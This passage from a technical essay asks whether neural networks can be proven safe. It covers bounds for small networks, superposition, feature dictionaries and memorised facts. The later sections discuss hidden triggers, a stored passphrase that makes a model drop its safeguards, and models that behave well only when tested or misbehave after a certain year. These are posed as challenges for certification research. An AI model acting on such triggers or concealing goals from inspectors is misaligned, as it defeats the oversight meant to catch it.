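The quality of the explanation still affected how tight the bound was. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to rank one. Where this trend was clearest, it accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks.

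### Shuffling five objects and adding on a clock

Finding the largest number is a very simple task, so the method was worth trying on networks whose workings were in dispute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine shufflings. Given two shufflings of five objects, x and y, the network has to output the single shuffling z that has the same effect as both together. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 120² = 14,400 pairs to check.

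Two earlier teams had reverse-engineered such networks and reached different conclusions about the algorithm. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The neurons' weights come from small sets of vectors, and each shuffling only reorders the vectors within a set. In the main example, the vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. As a result, the score for an answer z depends, at least approximately, only on how z differs from the correct answer, not on the particular x and y the network received.

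This makes an idealised version of the network easy to check, because if it answers one pair correctly by some margin, it answers all 14,400 pairs correctly by the same margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the possible error is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must also be correct. This is the remainder inequality again, with the idealised network as the explained part.

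For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and checking it was three times as fast as brute force. With only the two earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound. Both explanations had seemed convincing enough to publish, which supports using proofs to test explanations. A false explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it wrong, because the checking program's result is valid whether or not the explanation is true.

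Still, a factor of three is small for an explanation that reduces 14,400 cases to one. Gross, who also worked on this project, told Filan that checking the idealised network takes very little computation. Essentially all of the proof consists of bounding the difference between it and the real network, which takes about as much work as running the network several times.

Yip and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in a network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. As Gross described it to Filan, the hidden neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron adding one rectangle to the total. By a symmetry argument, showing that the integral is positive is almost enough to show that the network gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues report that this made it possible to bound the network's error in linear time, which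 is close to the best possible, since just reading the weights takes that long.

But Gross called the bounds from this work "kind of bad". The rectangles overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and these errors mostly cancel. Nobody knows why they cancel as well as they do, so the proof can't rely on the cancellation.

### Prospects for larger models

Gross told Filan that he didn't expect useful proofs about today's deployed models as they are, except proofs that amount to running the model on every input and skipping near-duplicates, such as two texts that differ only in a capital letter. He thought proofs might be possible if developers changed the model to make it easier to prove things about, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. He had found no fundamental obstacle to this, but he expected it to be very difficult.

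One such change is to fine-tune the network until the noise that does nothing disappears. This is harder when the noise comes from circuits that do something important elsewhere, because removing it would break them. Gross suggested systematically arranging the directions that circuits use, so that a short calculation can bound how much they overlap. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, but confirming this normally means comparing every pair.

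Gross was advising a project on language models that used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all the layers at once. A proof would first calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then bound the error in that description. To avoid following the error through the network separately for every text, it would check how pairs of features interact. A million features make about 500 billion pairs, so this saves computation only if the dataset is enormous. Gross conceded that the method might not beat brute force, and he thought the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. The practical aim was to find the interactions that contribute most to the error, since these are what the crosscoder fails to explain.

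These interviews and experiments give little reason for optimism about certifying an existing model this way. Gross himself thought it made far more sense to prove things about what an AI system produces, such as computer code, than about the system. If a language model can write a small program to do a critical job, the program is much easier to verify than the model.

### Assuming no structure by default

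The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on networks that find the largest number but drew a different lesson from it. ARC thinks proofs are too strict for large networks, because they have to account for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving a lack of structure is notoriously hard in mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it would be very surprising if they weren't.

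ARC's heuristic explanations avoid the problem by treating quantities as unrelated by default. For π, this gives an estimate of one tenth. For the 32,768 terms with unknown signs, it gives a typical total of 181 and does not account for the possibility that they all have the same sign.

Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network that Gross and colleagues had studied. He roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. This is expected, since an estimate doesn't have to stay below the true accuracy, but it also means the estimate may be too high.

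### Surprise accounting

An estimate that can be wrong needs some measure of whether the explanation behind it is good enough. For proofs, one can look at length and tightness. ARC's equivalent is surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first quantity counts the facts in the explanation that happen to be true, so a fact with a 50% chance of being true adds one bit. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

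ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. It outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or 256 bits.

The final gate explains some of this. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so if those inputs are random, each TRUE costs only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs one bit. The total is

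1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. At the inputs to the first gates, exactly one of each pair of matching positions in the two halves has a NOT gate. At every later stage, either both positions have one or neither does. Describing this for 15 pairs takes another 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend slightly to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits, so the pattern saves barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe it.

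The last pattern makes it worthwhile. Wherever one half of the circuit has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The two halves therefore always output opposite values, so one of them is TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise is left, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require a proof. It looks for an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC calls this a full understanding. For example, if training had to choose among 2⁴⁰ possibilities to get a working network, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise leaves nothing more to explain.

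### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows how hard that standard is to reach. It collects trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, here all weights). ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network makes mistakes in a thin sliver where x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The sliver covers 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the inputs, about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured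 error rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of samples to find this sliver.

The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

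The second network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could no longer go through the regions one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. It combined them using approximate symmetries and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. ARC now "more-or-less" understands the network. It used what it learned from both networks to build a better version of each by hand, and its version of the second is right 99.99% of the time.

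The third network has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others help compute the largest number when one particular position is left out. This helps with the task because, if leaving out a position lowers the maximum, that position held the largest number and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time.

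But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in its hand-built network. It also didn't deal with the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. So ARC can plausibly explain the principle behind the network but can't estimate its accuracy well. It asked readers for a method that estimates this accuracy from the network's weights as efficiently as random sampling does, which should be possible under its matching sampling principle.

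Readers have made some progress. One found that three quantities predict the activity of four neurons well: the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Martin Keane found that the network is right every time if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Disabling almost any neuron badly hurts the network's accuracy. Keane also worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large input. With that pattern fixed, the later steps are all linear and combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. This matrix has only a few important directions.

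This description of the network is much simpler, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is how the other eight numbers disturb the calculation. The network makes no mistakes when only two inputs are non-zero, so its entire 4.7% error rate must come from that disturbance. When another commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy, Keane reported getting close, but no reader seems to have met ARC's challenge.

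People have largely explained a network with 32 parameters but failed to explain one with 432, where an explanation must account for everything the network does on its task. Language models have billions of parameters, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete explanation of one. An automatic method might still succeed where people working by hand have failed, and ARC regards this kind of analysis mainly as preparation for finding such a method.

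### Accuracy on the whole task and a single forbidden answer

These results all concern accuracy over a whole task, which is a poor stand-in for safety. The cubic proof's 95.31% bound guarantees nothing about the remaining 790,000 or so sequences, and the model could behave dangerously on some of them. The proofs also don't show whether a narrow safety property would have had a shorter proof.

Some narrower properties would probably have shorter proofs. One example is "never answers 0 when the sequence contains 63". The largest number in such a sequence is always 63, so the cubic proof would have to cover at most 64², or 4,096, combinations instead of 262,144. The network also only has to score some other number above 0, which is a weaker requirement than giving the right answer.

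Gross told Filan that his method for proving average accuracy can easily be adapted to prove that no bad input exists. It already divides the inputs into cases and finds the worst result in each, so one can weight the cases differently or require that none fails. He warned that the bounds might be much worse. For a language model, he suggested proving that, for every input up to some length, a second model would judge the output safe.

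He also gave an example of a narrow property that is hard to prove. To show that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", you have to rule out every attack that would let someone run any program through the browser, because that program could make it print. The proof therefore has to cover the security of nearly the whole browser, even though the property only concerns printing. Proving that a model never sends its own weights to a stranger could be similar if there are many ways the model might come to do it.

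The small networks can't show which of these cases is more typical. Each does only one thing, so almost every part of it affects whether the answer is right. Much of a language model may be irrelevant to a particular danger, but nobody has yet measured whether a proof can safely ignore those parts.

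## Whether superposition leaves too much noise for a short proof

Structureless noise ruined the shortest proofs about networks only 32 dimensions wide. Language models have much wider layers, but they also represent far more features than those layers have dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and a proof about one has to account for interference from the others.

### How five features fit into two dimensions

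Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

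The simplest case is a pair of features stored in opposite directions. Suppose features f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, and the layer stores only the number h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are active, when h is zero and both seem absent. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example to show why sharing a dimension is worthwhile when features are rare.

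They also describe three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the readouts for the other two to zero and the recovery is exact. But the three directions add up to zero, so when all three features are equally active, the layer is in the same state as when none is, and no probe of the layer can distinguish the two cases.

If other features completely cancel a dangerous feature at one layer, the model's later layers receive the same input as if it were absent, so it can't act through that layer. The greater worry for a certificate is the reverse error, where harmless features add up to a false reading of the dangerous one.

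### What a hundred other features add to a reading

A later component usually reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the layer's activations, with weights v. If wⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ is its strength, then

reading of feature i = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (v·wⱼ)fⱼ + v·ξ, summing over all j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from other features. The last term comes from ξ, the part of the activations that the listed features don't account for. In the remainder inequality, the interference and the ξ term would both belong to r(x).

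Suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions, and the model starts some dangerous behaviour whenever its reading of one feature exceeds 0.5. The feature reads 0 when absent and 1 when present. A certificate has to show that other features can't push the reading past 0.5 when this feature is absent.

Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and the signs of their overlaps are unrelated, the total noise is typically √100/64, or about 0.16. If all the overlaps have the same sign, it is 100/64, or about 1.56. The threshold therefore looks safe in the typical case, but this hasn't been proven for the worst case.

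The threshold is 3.2 times the typical disturbance, but even a random combination of features would exceed it about 7 times in 10,000. If a model took one such reading per query and handled a million queries a day, it would cross the threshold about 700 times a day. A layer of 14,400 dimensions would reduce the rate to about one in a billion.

The worst case can also be much worse than 1.56. If the layer stores a million features in random directions, the hundred that overlap most with the dangerous one have an average overlap of about 4/64, for a total of around 6. Such a set exists for practically any direction, so the geometry allows the overlaps to align. It remains uncertain whether any text activates those hundred features together.

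### Whether any text aligns the overlaps

There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose a hundred features from a million, and most of them probably correspond to no text anyone could write. But features don't occur together at random. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can share similar directions because each helps the model detect the other. The model gets no such help with an unusual combination such as Christmas in July.

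Training penalises interference between features that often occur together in the data. It has little effect on interference in combinations that the data almost never contain, and a hidden trigger would be among them. Attackers who search for prompts that break a model may in effect be searching for features whose interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

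Proving that no text produces the alignment would require knowing which features can be active together. That depends on all the earlier layers, which turn the text into features, so the proof would have to explain a large part of the model.

A proof that needs less computation would ignore which combinations of features are possible and use only the number of active features. The inspector calculates the overlap between the dangerous feature and each of the million others, then adds up the hundred largest. This takes about 4 billion multiplications, which is trivial for a modern computer. The total is a bound for every text on which at most a hundred other features are active, each at a strength between 0 and 1. In the example the total is about 6, so the proof fails. It would succeed if the overlaps were about thirteen times smaller.

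Such proofs would work for every feature if every overlap were smaller than the permitted error divided by the number of active features, which here is 0.5/100, or 0.005. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) start from this condition in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. By a standard estimate, a million random directions would satisfy it in about 2.2 million dimensions. A layer that wide could give every feature its own dimension, so there would be no point in superposition.

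Better arrangements exist, but Garg and colleagues prove a limit on them. When there are enough features, the width needed to read every feature accurately, whichever combination is active, grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once.

Vompa's result is much more favourable, because he asks only for a high probability of success. The width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of active features. If a given hundred of the million features are active and there is no other noise, his formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for reading all million to within 0.5 with 99% confidence. However, the 99% is a probability over random choices of directions. In a trained model the directions are already fixed, and an attacker can choose the combination of active features to suit them. So the result explains why a model can work well with heavily overlapping features, but it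 doesn't certify any particular model.

Garg and colleagues also show that the best weights for reading a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself, as long as they are nearly perpendicular to the other features. In 4,096 dimensions, someone designing a monitor could usually make its probe exactly perpendicular to a few thousand interfering features. This doesn't help with behaviour that the model triggers itself, because training has already fixed the weights the model uses to read features.

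### Computing with overlapping features

A model also has to compute new features, such as "the text contains a password and the reader is a stranger", from the ones it has stored. If two stored features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute whether both are present, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. But a thousand features make 499,500 pairs, and a layer doesn't have enough neurons to use one for each.

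In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe a network in which each neuron helps detect many pairs of features. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether that pair is present. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the correct value when few features are active. The researchers prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed for all the pairs grows only with the square root of the number of features, even when the features' input representations overlap.

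Those factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that one such factor in a related theorem would be about 25 billion for a million features. The theorems show what is possible in very large networks but give little information about the size of real ones.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough network with random weights already lets a probe read every pair. An inspector whose probe finds "password and stranger" inside a model therefore can't conclude that the model uses that combination. Small errors would accumulate from layer to layer in deep networks, so their construction adds layers that clean up the signal. If trained models do something similar, a proof would be considerably easier, because the errors would no longer multiply. But the clean-up can fail on a small fraction of inputs, and a proof about every input would have to cover those.

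Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove limits in the other direction. If one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of a million pairs, depending on how its weights are set, then different lists need different weights. A million outputs can come in 1,000,000! orders, so specifying the order alone takes log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits.

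In general, computing m such features takes on the order of m log m bits of parameters, so a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, which is roughly 1.4 million for 4,096 neurons, ignoring constant factors. The number of features a layer can store, rather than compute, may grow exponentially with its width.

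These bounds imply that if the pairs a network computes follow no pattern, any full description of its behaviour must be nearly as long as the most efficient set of weights. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list, and a particular network may have a far shorter description. For example, its pairs might follow a simple rule.

The bounds don't show that a property needs a long proof. Whether one particular pair can trigger a forbidden output may depend on a few weights, whatever the order of the other 999,999 pairs. The bounds also mean that a list of every feature a model computes can't be exponentially longer than the model, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to write one.

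It is less clear how much trained networks compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 simple functions. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that it did better than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to a quirk of the task, which had mixed the target functions together, and found that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

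Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, it computed half the functions and dropped the others. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, the network computed all of them, though imperfectly, with each function using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 functions. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily, so a developer who uses it to improve a model's worst cases might also make the model harder to decompose.

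### What feature dictionaries leave out

The short proof that adds up the hundred largest overlaps needs a complete list of features. Researchers usually get such lists from sparse autoencoders. Adler and Shavit mention the roughly twelve million features found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who found them thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of a complete list. Any of the missing features could overlap with the dangerous one.

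An autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, even on the inputs it handles best. The difference is the ξ in the formula for a reading. Interpretability researchers call it dark matter, as in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

A rough calculation shows how small this error would have to be. If 100 nearly perpendicular features are active at strength 1, the activations form a vector of length about √100, or 10. Suppose the autoencoder captures 90% of the squared length. The error then has a squared length of 10 and a length of about 3.2. If it points in a random direction, it changes the reading by about 3.2/64, or 0.05, which is harmless. If it points along the weights that read the dangerous feature, it changes the reading by up to 3.2. Guaranteeing a change below 0.5 without knowing the direction would require the autoencoder to capture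 99.75% of the squared length on every text, with no margin for interference from the listed features.

Work since 2025 has mostly made researchers more cautious about these dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. In theoretical work from 2025, Cui and colleagues found that, in the cases they analysed, the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

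Vompa suggests that features may be missing because a standard autoencoder identifies them in a single step, so it can separate only those that a linear probe could read. Transformers can in principle carry out a step-by-step search that separates more densely packed features, so a model might use features that its autoencoder can't find. Vompa's own autoencoder refines its estimate over several steps, which improved average feature recovery but doesn't bound ξ on every input. Ladner and Althoff address this directly by retraining against a verifier's bound, but only for one layer, and the sparse-autoencoder certificate for Llama failed in early layers because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

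### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers have tried to avoid this error by taking apart the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that the model needs only a few for any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the two main methods of 2025. The earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats each component as a change to the whole network and keeps those that contribute most to the output. Its successor learns to predict which components matter for an input, and its components are much simpler, each reading from one direction in a layer and writing to one other direction.

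In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a new method because its predecessor took too much computation and depended too heavily on its settings. The new method worked on slightly larger and more complex models and was better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models.

If the components add up to the original weights, they leave out no part of the network. But components that the method marks as unimportant for an input might still affect the output. A method that switches off these components at random might miss a combination that does.

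*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire and collaborators, 2026) addresses this by applying parameter decomposition to a language model. During training, an adversary tries to damage the model's behaviour as much as possible by choosing which supposedly unimportant components to switch off, and the decomposition has to preserve the behaviour anyway. Testing against an adversary is much closer to what a certificate needs than measuring an average error. But failing to find a damaging combination doesn't prove that none exists. The method also identifies the important components one input at a time, so an untested text might depend on others.

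### Training models with fewer connections

Developers could also train models with less overlap. The main example is a set of transformers that Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on that task. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. More accurate circuits were always possible, but they needed more connections.

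*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights each had their own explanation, and the zero weights need none. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense model used for comparison.

Fewer connections should make worst-case bounds much tighter. By the same square-root rule as for structureless noise, the worst possible total is 64 times the typical one for a neuron that reads all 4,096 dimensions, but only about 3.2 times for one with ten non-zero weights. But the circuits don't supply such a bound, because the experiments show only that the rest of the model is unimportant for a task, and a rare input could still make it matter.

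The main drawback of sparse models is that they keep only some of the language ability of ordinary ones, and the readable ones are still small. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. The training favors combinations of sparse and dense layers that still predict text well. To transfer a safety proof from the sparse model to the dense one, somebody would also have to bound the translation error on every input, and good average predictions don't provide that bound.

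### Whether only nearby features matter

On the pessimistic reading, superposition makes worst-case bounds fail for every property. Every feature overlaps slightly with almost every other, so a proof about any one feature has to allow for a million small disturbances, plus the error in the dictionary used to list the features. The calculation for 4,096 dimensions supports this if the feature directions are close to random.

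Elhage and colleagues found that features in their toy models often formed geometric arrangements in which each feature interfered with only a few others. If the same is true of language models, superposition may matter only for the features that overlap substantially with the dangerous one, and an inspector could check those few and ignore the rest. But the researchers suspected that these arrangements were at least partly peculiar to their toy models.

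There is also reason to expect dangerous features to be among the harder cases. In the toy models, the features least useful for reducing the training loss were the first to share dimensions. A feature that recognises a rare trigger would do little to reduce the average loss, so training would be unlikely to give it a dimension of its own.

The optimists are right that a proof about one property needs only the overlaps with one direction, which take little compute to calculate once somebody has the list of features. Whether the total overlap is small enough depends on the model, and for random directions it is about twelve times too large. A developer could make a short proof more likely to succeed by reserving one of the 4,096 dimensions for the dangerous feature and preventing everything else from writing to it. Interference in that layer would then be zero by construction. But the earlier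 layers would still have to compute the feature from others that overlap, so a false reading could arise before it reached the protected dimension.

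## Whether memorised facts must be part of the explanation

Memorised facts set a minimum length for any explanation that fully compresses a model's behaviour. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hacking contest at a Chinese university that began in 2014. Nobody can work out that date from other knowledge. Knowing that it falls between 1500 and 2025 still leaves about 500 possibilities, or 9 bits. If a model can state the year, a description that exactly reproduces its behaviour has to contain those 9 bits, and the same goes for every other fact of this kind.

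### Why accurate models memorise

Training might in principle produce a model that learns general rules and ignores such details. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that ignoring them can make the model much less accurate. By his definition, a learning algorithm memorises the label of a training example if the trained model gets that label right but probably wouldn't have done so without that example.

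His argument depends on data having a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a fifth of the images a classifier will be given belong to 200,000 rare kinds, each making up one image in a million. Suppose also that knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the label of another. In a training set of a million images, about 37% of these kinds, or 73,600, appear exactly once. A classifier that learns nothing from single examples has to guess the labels of new images of these 73,600 kinds, which make up 7.4% of all the images it will be given.

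A classifier also cannot memorise only the useful examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, explains that during training a mislabelled image is statistically indistinguishable from a good example of a rare kind. The most accurate classifier therefore also memorises some mislabelled images, and these have no pattern that would allow a shorter description of them.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's theory, but warns that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. The theory is also about classification labels, and a language model with a search engine could look up many rare facts instead of storing them. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples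 can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can hold by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, and the other details were random. Given the number of options they report for each detail, a biography holds about 47 bits, not counting the name.

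After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters. This held across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. The models could also use what they had stored, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday, so they had done more than memorise sentences. They had to encounter each fact about 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per parameter, and stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 encounters.

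Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. They then measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode those strings with the trained model. The total saving rose as they added more strings, then levelled off at what they took as the model's capacity. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

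The two figures probably differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people, which the models had to learn from varied sentences and connect to the right name. Morris and colleagues counted any information about the exact training strings, whether or not the model could use it for anything else.

Newer figures vary more. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers trained on random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, stored at least 2 bits per parameter when added to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity depends on the architecture, the training and the data, so neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter applies to all models.

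### A 70-billion-parameter model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store

70 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 252 × 10⁹ bits, or about 31 gigabytes.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 17.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words, which is about 27 gigabytes of plain text at six characters per word. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A complete description could therefore be considerably shorter than the model. But if the model were full of unrelated facts, nobody could compress it by more than a factor of about 4.5 at the higher estimate of capacity, or 8 at 2 bits per parameter.

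These figures are capacities, so 31 gigabytes is an estimate of the most that memorised facts could add to a description, and a real model may have stored less. Morris and colleagues measured their figure on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 70 billion is a large extrapolation. They also found that models trained on real text memorise until they reach capacity and then rely more on general patterns, which take up less space.

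Li offers evidence that facts take up a lot of room in real models. He tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If newer models stored facts as efficiently as they store skills, it should have risen by 1.3 points a month.

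The test's estimates of a model's size can easily be off by a factor of three. But if Li is right, people may find shorter and shorter explanations of how models reason, while the list of memorised facts stays the same length.

### One description for every fact

People who favour short explanations can accept all of this and reply that a certificate doesn't need the list of facts. Describing how the model retrieves any fact and then uses it may be enough. A proof based on that description would have to work whatever the facts were, as the proof about the stored-answers model did.

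In late 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out this mechanism in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, by studying how it recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found that early layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name, the next few layers add a direction that represents the sport, and later attention heads carry it to the output. But they couldn't explain how the neurons in the middle step look up the right sport. They came to suspect that there was little to find, because looking up unrelated facts doesn't require a network to compute anything meaningful along the way.

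That is a problem for anyone who wants to understand every neuron, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know the lookup's inputs and possible outputs, provided they can limit those outputs.

Theorists have since learned to build such lookups by hand. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula that sets a layer's weights from a list of facts without training, and transformers can use the layer to recall the facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows that one such construction needs parameters in proportion to F log F for F facts, if the inputs and outputs are evenly spread out. Choosing one of F answers takes log₂ F bits, so F facts contain F log₂ F bits and no method could do better by more than a constant factor.

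For a layer built this way, the explanation is a short recipe plus a long list, and a proof could use the recipe alone. Trained layers are harder to explain. They store the same number of facts in about a sixth to a tenth of the parameters that one of the better constructions needs, so they may use a method that the recipe doesn't capture.

Suppose someone could show that no fact, whatever its content, can move the danger score by more than 0.1, and that the model uses at most three facts in any one decision. Together, the facts could then move the score by at most 0.3, which is within the 0.4 margin from the earlier example of the remainder inequality. The certificate would remain valid if the developer later corrected some facts, as long as both limits still held.

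### A hidden goal

"Does not act on a hidden goal" seems provable this way, because a model's goals presumably don't depend on memorised facts such as the year a contest began.

Facts can still determine when a model acts on a goal. The model that misbehaves only in 2032 needs facts about the world to recognise the year, and a model that behaves well only when tested needs facts about what tests look like. A proof could avoid listing such facts by showing that the model wouldn't pursue the goal whatever it believed about the date or whether it was being tested.

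Stored associations that lead directly to actions are harder to deal with. A model could learn that a certain passphrase means it should drop its safeguards, and store this the same way it stores a person's birthday. A proof that has to hold for every possible list of facts would fail, because some of those lists contain this association. The inspector would have to show that lookups can supply names and dates but never a decision to act. To do that, she needs to know what the directions in the model's activations represent, which brings back the problem of incomplete feature dictionaries.

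### Dangerous knowledge

The claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge is about the list of facts it has memorised, so a description of how retrieval works can't establish it. The relevant part of the list is also likely to be hard to find. A dangerous procedure that takes 10,000 bits to specify would occupy about 5,000 of 70 billion parameters, at 2 bits each, and nobody knows which ones unless training has confined such knowledge to chosen parameters.

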